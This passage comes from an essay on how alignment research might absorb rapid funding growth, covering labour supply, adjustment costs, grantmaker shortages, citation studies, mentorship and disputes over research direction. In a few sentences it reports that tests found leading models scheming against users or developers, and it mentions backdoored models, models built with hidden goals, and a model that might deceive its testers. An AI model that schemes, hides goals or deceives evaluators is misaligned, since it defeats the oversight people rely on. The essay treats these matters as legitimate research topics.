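| 1 | 41% | 41% |
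| 4 | 74% | 15% |

How much extra funding increases the number of researchers rather than their pay depends on where recruits can come from. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the American government greatly increased research spending when most scientists it could hire were American, and salaries rose sharply. The doubling of the NIH budget could draw on scientists from all over the world, so Freeman and Van Reenen expected the number of scientists to rise more, and their pay to rise less, than after Sputnik.

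For alignment, the elasticity of supply is probably high for beginners and low for experienced researchers. Fellowships already turn away most applicants, and thousands of machine-learning researchers work on nearby problems. METR's salaries, by contrast, rose steeply while its staff barely grew. A grant for senior hires may therefore mostly move them between safety organisations at higher salaries. Higher pay can still attract people from AI companies' other teams and persuade more students to enter the field, but the students will take years to become senior.

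### Adjustment costs

Even when suitable people are available, existing staff have to interview and train them, find them projects, and reorganise teams that worked well at their old size. Economists usually assume that these adjustment costs rise more than proportionately with the speed of growth, and often that they rise with its square.

If creating x posts in a year costs x² units, creating 100 posts in one year costs 10,000 units. Creating 20 posts a year for five years costs 400 units a year, or 2,000 in total, which is a fifth as much for the same 100 posts.

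In a small research group, the cost would rise more steeply as more newcomers join. The first few go to mentors with time to spare, the next few take time from mentors' own research, and after that newcomers start to train each other. The exact square is an assumption made for convenience. However, Freeman and Van Reenen note that expanding all at once would be better if most of the cost were a fixed sum that a funder had to pay once, such as the cost of a building.

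Growing slowly also has a drawback, because less research gets done in the meantime. A field with 100 posts from the start gets 500 years of work in five years, while one that builds up to 100 by adding 20 at the start of each year gets only 300. Freeman and Van Reenen say their analysis leaves out any special advantage of getting results early, including the help those results give to later research.

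To compare the two losses, the table measures everything in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is a year of one researcher's work. Suppose that creating all 100 posts at once would use up 200 researcher-years, a figure invented for this example.

| Years taken to add 100 posts | Adjustment cost | Work lost by waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
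| 3 | 67 | 100 | 167 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 240 |

Spreading the expansion over two years is best here, and spreading it over five is worse than doing it all at once. If creating N posts at once uses up A researcher-years in adjustment, the best time to take is about √(2A/N) years. If adjustment used up 500 researcher-years instead of 200, the best time would be about three years. So the argument for gradual growth supports growing no faster than the field can absorb people, but it doesn't justify spreading every expansion over a decade.

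A deadline strengthens the case for hiring quickly. If the results are useful only within three years, hiring all 100 researchers at once gives 300 researcher-years before the deadline, while hiring 20 a year gives 120, or 60% less. With a ten-year deadline, the figures are 1,000 and 800, a difference of only 20%. Some people in alignment expect AI systems more capable than humans within a few years, and for them the savings from slow growth may arrive too late to matter. But these figures hold only if newcomers are useful immediately. If they need two years of training, hiring everyone at once gives only 100 researcher-years before a three-year deadline, and the training takes time from people who could have been working on the problem.

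Fast growth also causes trouble when it stops, even without a budget cut. A field of 1,000 researchers that loses a tenth of them each year needs 100 recruits a year to stay the same size. If it grows by 200 a year to reach 2,000 in five years, it must recruit 380 people in the fifth year, 200 to grow and 180 to replace those who leave. In the sixth year, when growth has stopped, it needs only 200 recruits, so openings for newcomers fall by almost half. If the same growth took ten years, openings would fall by about 31%.

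### Alignment funding

Donors spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* reports that funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, spent about $40 million in 2019. One funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient provided the 2025 figure privately and is the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

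These totals cover AI policy and other work as well as technical alignment, and they don't all count the same donors. But funding is growing far faster than the NIH's budget did when it doubled over five years. Coefficient planned to multiply its spending by about two and a half in one year. If the number of people in the field grew by 25% over the same year, the money available for each of them would double.

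Funding may grow much more once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could then give a combined $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a similar projection from Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, of roughly $40 billion a year in new American giving if both companies list their shares. Both projections cover every charitable cause. If 2% of Ransohoff's range went to AI safety, the field would receive about $0.7 billion to $2 billion a year.

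Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. Its IPO raised $81.3 billion, the most ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price was $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97.

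The company listed when American share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan. Employees who want to donate can't yet protect most of their wealth from a further fall, because they could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*).

### Too few people to give the money away

By one rough estimate from March 2026, the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they gave away $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million.

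Coefficient's grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that staff time often limits how much they give, and other large funders reported the same. Luke Muehlhauser, who helps run Coefficient's AI work, expects a new grantmaker there to direct over $30 million in their first year. He adds that when Coefficient hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that there were too few advisers to find and check projects for them.

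A slow funding decision can stop a project from starting. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, describes two researchers who were leaving a large AI company and had other job offers. Coefficient gave them money to start an organisation, and Brewer thinks they would probably have gone elsewhere if the decision had taken longer.

Muehlhauser was recruiting grantmakers when he made these claims, and 80,000 Hours wrote its guide to encourage people to apply. Still, a funder has little to gain by saying that it can't spend its money, since that encourages donors to give elsewhere. The claim that funders would spend more if grantmakers had more time is therefore fairly credible. Whether the extra spending would speed up progress is less clear, because that depends on how good the unfunded projects are.

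Peter Favaloro, a technical safety grantmaker, gave a more mixed account when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical grants. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. If that is still true, more grantmakers would soon face a shortage of people who can lead projects or of worthwhile projects.

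Grantmakers can help ease that shortage, because they also look for founders and suggest projects to them. One grantmaker at Coefficient persuaded a policy institute to start a fellowship it had been considering. But the job requires knowledge of the field and good judgement about people, as good mentoring does. A technical researcher who becomes a grantmaker may help dozens of projects without supervising any of them.

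A funder that is short of staff can also spend more by making larger grants to organisations it already knows. These grants take little extra time to assess, but the organisations then have to find people to hire. NIH professors with larger grants hired postdocs, and alignment organisations would probably hire similarly junior people, since those are the ones they can find.

### How far the NIH comparison goes

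Alignment research has the same features that made the doubling go badly. Money is growing faster than the number of senior people, junior researchers are the easiest to hire, and one funder is so large that its decisions affect almost everyone. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient provided well over half of AI safety funding up to 2024.

Alignment is a much smaller field than biomedicine, which could help or hurt it when money arrives quickly. The NIH was paying for about 46,000 research grants in 2003, whereas McAleese counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety in 2025. A small field can quickly recruit trained people from a huge neighboring one, and many machine-learning researchers could start work on alignment without another PhD. But 500 recruits, who would hardly change the size of American biomedicine, would almost double the field that McAleese counted,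 and training them would leave their mentors little time for other work.

Alignment also has few tenured posts. Biomedical postdocs waited for years in the hope of a permanent professorship, and the extra money let them wait longer. Someone leaving an alignment fellowship has less reason to wait and can often find well-paid work in the AI industry. Fellowships also last months instead of years, so programmes can shrink their intake before many people have committed themselves. But a tenured professor who loses a grant usually keeps their job and can return to the subject later, while staff at a nonprofit that loses its main grant may have to leave within months and may not return to the field.

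The most worrying difference is the source of the money. Congress let the NIH's budget shrink by about a tenth over several years. If half of alignment's funding came from people whose wealth was in AI shares, and those shares lost half their value, the field could lose a quarter of its income in a year. AI companies might cut their own safety teams at the same time. A single donor's decisions are also a risk. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient's money, has already stopped funding some of the causes Coefficient used to support.

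Tying alignment funding to AI shares has some merit. If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise and bring in money when the work is most urgent, and if AI disappoints, the field will need less. But share prices also fall for reasons that have little to do with AI's capabilities. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions investors' worries about debt and the cost of data centres, neither of which makes alignment less urgent. A crash could temporarily help organisations like METR hire, because they would no longer have to compete with such valuable shares, provided their own donors still had money.

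Funders can reduce the risk by selling shares early, making grants that last several years and keeping a reserve. Freeman and Van Reenen suggested adding a small amount to every research grant, which universities would save to support researchers when funding levelled off. They had no evidence on how well this would work.

Suppose a field's income is $100 million in one year, $200 million in each of the next three, and $100 million a year after that. If the field spends all its income each year, it doubles in size and then halves. If it instead spends $150 million a year from the second year, its savings last until the end of the seventh, and it then has to cut spending by a third instead of a half. Both plans spend $1 billion over the seven years. But the cautious plan spends $550 million in the first four years instead of $700 million, so a funder who thinks those four years matter most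 would have good reason to reject it.

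## Does a larger field find new directions or settle into old ones?

In the simple model, q, the share of effort that goes to directions that help, stays the same however many researchers arrive. In practice, growth could raise or lower q. A larger field can try more ideas at once, so it may find a good one sooner. But if most newcomers work on ideas that already have followers, the field will produce more papers without exploring many more ideas.

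### Large fields keep citing the same papers

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) compared fields of different sizes using 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and 1.8 billion citations. It measured the size of each of the 241 subjects in the Web of Science, a large database of journal articles, by the number of papers published in it in a year.

They measured how concentrated attention was by calculating the share of citations that went to the most-cited papers. In electrical and electronic engineering, the shares changed as follows:

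| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 0.1% | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The study measured turnover by comparing the order of a field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with their order in the next. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stays the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Across all subjects, the predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one publishing 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% lost about 17% of theirs, a rate that would leave them with less than a sixth of their yearly citations after ten years.

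Chu and Evans propose two reasons. First, readers and reviewers have too many papers to judge each on its merits, so they fall back on work they know and make sense of a new paper by relating it to a famous one. Authors learn to present their work that way and avoid ideas that don't fit. Second, new papers compete with each other for readers. In a small field, a good paper gains readers gradually, as people find it in other papers' references. Among papers published in 1980 that eventually reached their field's top 0.1%, the predicted median time to do so was nine years in a field of 1,000 papers and less than one year in a field of 100,000. Chu and Evans infer that in a large field, newer papers draw readers away before an idea can spread slowly, so a paper becomes famous almost at once or not at all.

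Experienced researchers behave this way too. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans followed individual authors in electrical engineering. The same author's citations were each about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1% when the field was ten times larger. The field's size when the author entered it mattered far less, so hiring senior people would not protect a field from this problem.

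Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't fully separate a field's size from its age. A young field may try many approaches, settle on a productive one and then grow because of it. When they compared each subject with itself over time and adjusted for the calendar year, the rank correlation rose by 0.09 with a tenfold increase in papers, about as much as with 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply a rise of almost 0.25, so well over half of the apparent effect of size may come from age and other differences between subjects.

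Chance probably also explains some of the larger year-to-year changes in small fields' citation rankings. A paper that would normally get 25 citations in a year can easily get 20 or 30, which is enough to change its rank, while one that would normally get 2,500 will seldom vary by more than 100. Rankings in small fields will therefore change more even if researchers' opinions stay the same.

A stable ranking also doesn't prove that a field has stopped advancing. The most-cited paper in molecular biology has been the same every year since 1982, and it describes a way to measure protein. Chu and Evans agree that molecular biology has not stagnated. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) rejects the idea that useful methods like this could explain the whole result in physics, where the most-cited papers in one leading journal are not about methods.

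### The dispute over disruptive papers

Chu and Evans also found that large fields publish fewer disruptive papers, meaning papers that replace earlier work instead of extending it. They used an index that other researchers had developed:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If F is 6, B is 4 and R is 10, D is (6 − 4)/(6 + 4 + 10), or 0.1. The predicted share of papers with a positive D was 49% in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000.

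This result is less secure than the one about turnover, because the index depends on how many references a paper has. If a paper has 40 references instead of five, a later paper that cites it is more likely to cite one of those references too, which moves the later paper from F to B. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) calculated scores for about 47 million papers and found that the average turned negative at around 11 references. If papers in larger fields have longer reference lists, part of the fall from 49% to 13% comes from the longer lists and is unrelated to new ideas.

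Huang and Xie challenged a well-known 2019 study by Wu, Wang and Evans. According to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), that study covered 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software, and found that teams of three or fewer more often introduced new ideas, while large teams more often developed recent, popular ones. A funder who accepted this finding might pay for many tiny alignment groups instead of a few big ones.

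Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single authors. The larger teams' papers then scored as more disruptive. They also scored as more disruptive when Huang and Xie measured each paper against one reference at a time and averaged the results.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within weeks in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, arguing that the averaging makes almost any famous paper look disruptive. If a paper has 1,000 citations, a reference with fewer than 500 citations can't produce a negative score, because fewer than half of the papers citing the famous paper could also cite that reference. Most references have few citations, so they pull the average up. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that scored below zero on the original index, 106 scored above zero on the new one.

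Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists, and found that teams were more likely than single authors to write papers in the lowest 5% of the original index. But large teams may write more of the papers at both extremes. Huang and Xie reported that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, while comparable papers had 2.22. There is currently no good reason to prefer a team just because it is small.

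Researchers have a similar dispute about whether science as a whole has become less disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) claimed that it had, after studying almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, blame missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Such entries have become rarer, which lowers the average score. When Holst and colleagues removed papers with perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. They also checked 100 papers listed as having no references and found that 93 had some.

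Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, checked their critics' data against other databases and found that a fifth of the entries they could match were not research. The critics' data included hundreds of *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* books. When they removed the entries without references, they found that the average paper's disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Percentiles can make a small change look large here, because most papers score close to zero. By their own figures, a paper in the middle of the ranking would overtake 43% of all papers by gaining 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1.

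Park and colleagues cite several studies in which disruptiveness rose in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. This exception matters more for alignment than the overall trend does.

### When a leading scientist dies

Established researchers may also keep new ideas out. After a star scientist dies, the star's collaborators publish less, but outsiders move into the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines who those outsiders were and what had kept them away. It covers the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and compares them with similar subfields whose stars lived.

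After a star scientist died, people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more in the subfield than expected from the comparison. Within five years, this increase made up for the fall in collaborators' output. It was largest among the most highly cited papers and absent among papers with few citations. Most of the additional authors were outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere and mostly did not cite the star.

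The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders out deliberately. Only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH grant review panels in the five years before they died, and only three edited journals. The increase was larger after the deaths of the most accomplished stars, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to compete with them. Fewer outsiders entered where a star's collaborators sat on funding panels or where researchers mostly worked with each other, though these differences were often small enough to be due to chance.

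In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they are more cautious about whether science gains overall. The outsiders did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would otherwise have done in other subfields.

In alignment, established researchers control entry more directly than those stars did. Mentors choose their fellows and often the projects, and until 2024 one donor provided well over half of the money for AI safety. But most safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences come from people with no visible link to a safety organisation, and a professor with a salary and a laboratory can study alignment without anyone's permission. There are also more funders now. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field with data up to June 2026, counts about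 $159 million from UK AISI and its predecessor and $74 million from ARIA, another British government agency.

An outsider who needs a grant or a fellowship still has to persuade people who built their reputations on existing agendas. Funders could reduce this dependence by letting scientists from outside those agendas judge some applications.

### Cautious choices add up

A field can also explore too little even without gatekeepers, because a safe project is often better for a researcher's career. *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery* (Rzhetsky et al., 2015) used millions of biomedical papers and patents from a 30-year period to map which chemicals researchers had linked, and inferred how they chose the next link to study. Most researchers stayed close to molecules already known to be important, and they became more cautious over time.

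Rzhetsky and co-authors then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the map. The cautious strategy worked well at the start, when there was a lot to find near the best-known molecules. Once researchers had explored those areas, riskier strategies uncovered the rest of the map much faster. Publishing failed experiments would also have helped by stopping others from repeating them.

Suppose exactly one of ten research directions will solve a problem. The most popular has a 28% chance of being right, and the other nine have an 8% chance each. Ten researchers who each want the best chance of personal success will all choose the popular direction, and the field will solve the problem 28% of the time. If each takes a different direction, one of them will always solve it.

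This assumes that one person is enough to find out whether a direction works. If it takes five, ten people spread across ten directions will solve nothing. Their best plan is to form two groups of five, which together have a 36% chance of success. A field of 50 could then cover all ten directions. But if the 40 newcomers all join the popular direction and the second group follows them, the chance of success falls back to 28%.

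### Alignment is still small

Chu and Evans found the clearest effects in fields that publish tens of thousands of papers a year. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* searched preprints by keyword and counted 351 safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, many of which are not about alignment. By Chu and Evans's adjusted estimate, that elevenfold growth would raise the rank correlation between one year's most-cited papers and the next year's by only about 0.09. If alignment researchers are all working on the same few ideas, the number of papers is probably not the main reason.

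Alignment may not stay small for long. At the growth rate of those four years, about 80% a year, the wider safety field would publish 10,000 papers a year before the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2031. Growth this fast rarely lasts, but 10,000 papers a year is not far off.

The 2025 count may understate how much alignment researchers have to read, because they also need to follow machine learning in general, a far larger field. An interpretability researcher might therefore rely on famous papers as much as anyone in a large field does.

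On the other hand, people at dedicated safety organisations often know each other and can hear about a good idea in conversation. This helps them notice new work by insiders, but it may make the field harder to enter. In the study of star scientists' deaths, close-knit subfields seemed to attract fewer outsiders.

### Do fellows copy their mentors?

Fellowships train many of the field's newcomers, so their projects give some idea of where the field is heading. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg collected the projects and mentor groups that four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) had listed publicly, and labelled each with its research themes. Garg treats every project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn.

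Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs, is among the most popular subjects in AI safety, but it does not seem to be crowding out other subjects in published work. According to the counts in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, papers on it were equal to about 20% of all safety papers in 2021, 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. These percentages are rough because the interpretability papers and the safety papers were counted with separate keyword searches.

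Lists of projects mainly show what mentors want to supervise. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026 under the names of the mentors who proposed them. One project, on detecting harmful intentions inside a model, is tagged with alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. If most projects have several tags, a theme can appear in a large share of them but be the main subject of only a few.

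Some mentors openly want fellows to work on the mentor's own ideas. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page, projects should at least draw on a method his team developed for breaking a network's parameters into understandable parts, and preferably build on it. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability mentor, explains on MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page that he chooses the next steps himself because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast from scratch.

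Working on a mentor's agenda is probably a sensible way to train a beginner in ten weeks. Someone who has never finished an alignment project is unlikely to invent a good agenda in that time, and may learn more by helping with one that the mentor understands well. The field loses variety only if fellows never move on from their mentors' agendas.

Nobody seems to have measured how often fellows keep working in their mentors' research areas. A programme could record applicants' interests before assigning them to mentors, then check what they were working on three years later. Suppose that, among people who arrived with similar interests, 60% of those with an interpretability mentor were working on interpretability, compared with 30% of those with other mentors. Mentors would be strongly influencing the field's direction. If the two figures were about equal, fellows would mostly be following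 their own interests.

Even people from other disciplines may move towards existing work. PIBBSS, a fellowship that recruits researchers from fields such as biology, philosophy and mathematics, reported that its 2024 projects dealt more with present-day machine learning than its 2023 projects did. One fellow moved into developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's structure forms during training, and *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* suggests he might not have done so without the fellowship. The programme counts this as a success, which it may well be. But a funder who supports outsiders because they think differently should check whether they still think differently at the end of the fellowship.

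Recruiting different mentors is the most direct way to broaden what fellows work on. In summer 2024, MATS added at least four mentors who specialised in governance, and fellows began to work on governance alongside interpretability, evaluations and other technical subjects. The same approach could work for a neglected area of alignment if someone in that area is able to mentor.

### New lines of work

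Several important directions appeared while the field was growing. Redwood Research, founded in 2021, began work on AI control and had a formal agenda by 2023. METR started in 2022 as ARC Evals to test models for dangerous abilities. In 2024 researchers began to build "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw, such as a hidden goal, for others to study. Groups devoted to monitoring a model's written reasoning followed.

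Growth in the number of researchers may not have caused these new directions to appear. Monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only once models could reason in writing, and there was little point in testing for dangerous abilities before any model was close to having them. Improvements in AI keep giving alignment researchers new things to study, so the field should be less likely than one with an unchanging subject to settle permanently on old questions. Having more researchers probably helped the field respond faster to these improvements.

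Experienced people started most of these lines of work, though newcomers contributed early. A former MATS fellow runs Apollo Research, which reported in December 2024 that five of six leading models schemed against their users or developers in tests. This example supports training people within existing agendas, if some of them later lead their own organisations.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, and 7 in 2025. Its author warns that the recent numbers are high partly because recent years are easier to document. A new organisation can also pursue an existing direction. At least six of those founded around that time work on interpretability, including Decode Research, which a MATS fellow co-founded to build tools for it.

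Other directions have shrunk or left the field. Training models on human preferences began as safety research and is now a standard part of building commercial AI. Papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and it disappeared from discussions of safety because it succeeded. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent would reason and choose, also declined. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* attributes this to donors losing interest once large language models made experiments more attractive. In 2024 MIRI, the institute most associated with the subject, moved from technical research to communications and policy.

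The donors may have been right, but the decision would be hard to reverse. If agent foundations turned out to be necessary, the field would first have to find people who could still teach the subject.

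## Can alignment researchers tell which directions are worth pursuing?

When donors moved away from agent foundations, they were betting that experiments on language models would be more useful than mathematics. Nobody has been able to show whether they were right. Some people think this uncertainty limits alignment research more than any shortage of staff does.

People who hold this view often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", a word that comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm is a past achievement that researchers agree to build on, and from which they learn which questions to ask and what a good answer looks like. Before Newton, writers on optics belonged to rival schools, and each felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. In a field with a paradigm, a supervisor can give a beginner a small puzzle and be fairly sure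 that solving it will help, but in a field without one, the supervisor may be wrong about the whole subject.

### Easy problems and important ones

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, hoped for years that the field would develop a paradigm and speed up. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he wrote that this hope was "basically dead" because most researchers had settled on easy problems instead of ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He compared them to a drunk who drops his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

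Wentworth explains this with two imaginary newcomers who each spend a few months on a fellowship or small grant. Alice studies how to extract the information a model holds even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves into governance. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question too hard to judge alone. He gets small but visible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

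Suppose 100 newcomers start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. Each year, 20% of those working on hard problems and 70% of those working on easy ones produce enough results to continue. After two years, four people are still working on hard problems and 49 on easy ones, even if the hard problems matter far more.

Wentworth adds that many people turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to start, and later come up with reasons for avoiding it. He blames recruitment through student clubs, which he thinks attract people without enough technical knowledge. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and keep them mostly separate from the existing field.

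The story of Alice and Bob is plausible, but as Wentworth acknowledges, it would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones, so it can't show that researchers have chosen badly. He assumes they have and refers readers to other essays for the argument. A later reviewer of the essay replied that much of what he criticises is a sensible preference for problems that people can solve.

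They disagree mostly about whether partial progress helps. Suppose solving a hard problem is worth 100 units, and one researcher raises the chance of solving it by 0.1 percentage points. Solving an easier problem is worth 5 units, and the same researcher could raise the chance of solving it by 10 percentage points. The easier problem is then the better choice, with an expected value of 0.5 units against 0.1. But if its solution is useless until somebody solves the hard problem, working on it is worth almost nothing.

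### Three ways direction can be scarce

Alignment research could lack good direction for several reasons, and a funder would need to respond differently to each. It may be that nobody has an idea that would work. A few people might have one, but others can't tell who they are. Or researchers might know roughly what they should work on, but do something else because it offers better pay or a more secure job.

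| What is scarce | What one would expect to see | What a funder could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas | The ablest researchers try many approaches and none gets far | Many different attempts, with time to think |
| Ways to recognise good ideas | Respected researchers confidently back conflicting directions | Better tests of results, and records of who judged well |
| Incentives to pursue good ideas | Researchers rate neglected work highly but do not do it | Secure, well-paid posts for neglected work |

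Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the field lacks both good ideas and a way to recognise them. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that the field was making no real progress and had no "recognition function" to identify real progress if it happened. He predicted that a billion dollars in funding would produce mostly noise. Coefficient Giving planned to spend more than that on AI safety in 2026.

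Suppose a tenth of proposed projects would help. If reviewers approve 60% of those and 40% of the rest, only 14% of the projects they fund will help. If they instead approve 90% of the helpful projects and 10% of the rest, half will. Better judgement would therefore raise q, the useful share of effort, from 14% to 50% without any new ideas. More money would not change either percentage, although it would pay for more useful projects. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the useless projects also hinder the useful ones, for example by making good papers harder to find.

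Wentworth is less pessimistic about ideas. He says that some people, especially physicists, see ways into the hard problems, and gives the audience at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as an example. But one of ILIAD's organisers, while sharing some of his concerns, found his blanket dismissal of other work silly and called research on debate, which Wentworth's misguided Bob works on, vitally important. If people Wentworth admires disagree with him about debate, a funder can't find good directions just by asking the right group.

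People also judge directions by who supports them. One reply to Wentworth's essay argues that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people decided that any approach like agent foundations was doomed. MIRI's failure is some evidence against its approach, but it doesn't show that a different team using it would fail.

Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, puts more weight on incentives. In 2026 he wrote that he wished the typical safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, but that jobs and funding discourage this. Several people replied that good ambitious research is also harder, and that beginners probably shouldn't attempt it.

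### What experiments can settle

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker now that researchers can test ideas on capable models instead of only reasoning about imaginary ones. In 2026, Richard Ngo, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had a long exchange with the leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team about how much researchers can learn from those tests. The team studies how people can supervise AI on work that is hard to check.

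In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo argues that work done in the name of alignment did a great deal to speed up AI. Researchers at OpenAI justified WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly by saying that looking things up would make models more honest. According to Ngo, WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Training on human preferences also made models much more useful, and people preferred the answers of one model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Ngo doesn't claim to know whether speeding up AI has been bad for the world. If it has, the simple model is too optimistic, because it leaves out the possibility that a direction does harm.

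The Anthropic researcher replied that progress on alignment will inevitably make AI products better, so alignment work isn't necessarily a mistake just because it speeds up AI. He also defended starting with simple methods, because if researchers tried debate first and it seemed to work, they couldn't tell whether ordinary human feedback would have worked as well. He thinks practical applications are a good way to separate real insights from illusory ones, and that Ngo trusts argument too much, which leaves him susceptible to fads.

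Ngo answered that researchers learn very little by asking only whether a method works. He prefers research into puzzling phenomena, such as "grokking", in which a neural network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. He says other scientists can take decades to recognise a breakthrough of this kind.

Practical tests are the better guide for a funder who has to choose this year, but they will miss some ideas that have no immediate use. Directions are also hard to judge in hindsight. In the exchange, the Anthropic researcher said he would seriously reconsider his career if Ngo could show that this kind of alignment research had made things worse overall. Ngo replied that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened without it.

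Some problems are easier to agree on because researchers can measure progress on them. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals from the funder now named Coefficient Giving, describes several. One is "unlearning", which means making a model forget dangerous information. A method passes only if an adversary who can inspect and change every number in the model still can't recover the information, and existing methods fail badly. Another is detecting "backdoors", which are hidden signals that make a model misbehave. One team builds a model with a backdoor, and others try to detect or remove it. Early backdoors survived standard safety training, but later teams made progress on detecting and removing them.

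It is less clear whether success on today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo calls this an open question for methods that find and fix a model's worst behaviour. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, so people can be pleased with current models and still worry about later ones.

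Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett argued in *PSA* (2026) that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. A reply put the number at a few hundred. The gap depends mostly on whether one counts people who improve current models in the hope that the lessons will apply to later ones. The reply argued that many of these lessons will, but accepted that incremental methods might fail if AI improves very quickly. A partial test would be to apply a method developed on one generation of models to the next without changing it. Repeated success would be encouraging, although a model able to deceive its testers might behave differently from all earlier ones.

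Another argument, from history, is that researchers find good directions by working, not by choosing well at the start. A commenter on the same post pointed out that physicists built experimental nuclear piles between 1939 and 1941 to measure quantities they could not calculate from theory. Another answered that the physicists already knew what to measure. They understood that a chain reaction grows once each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split, so they could tell from every experiment how close they were to achieving one. Alignment researchers have no comparable number, which makes it harder for them to learn from trial and error.

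### The case of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the best example of a popular direction that its own researchers have reconsidered. The original aim was to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, turning their calculations into steps people can follow. If that worked, developers could look for a hidden goal inside a model instead of waiting for it to misbehave.

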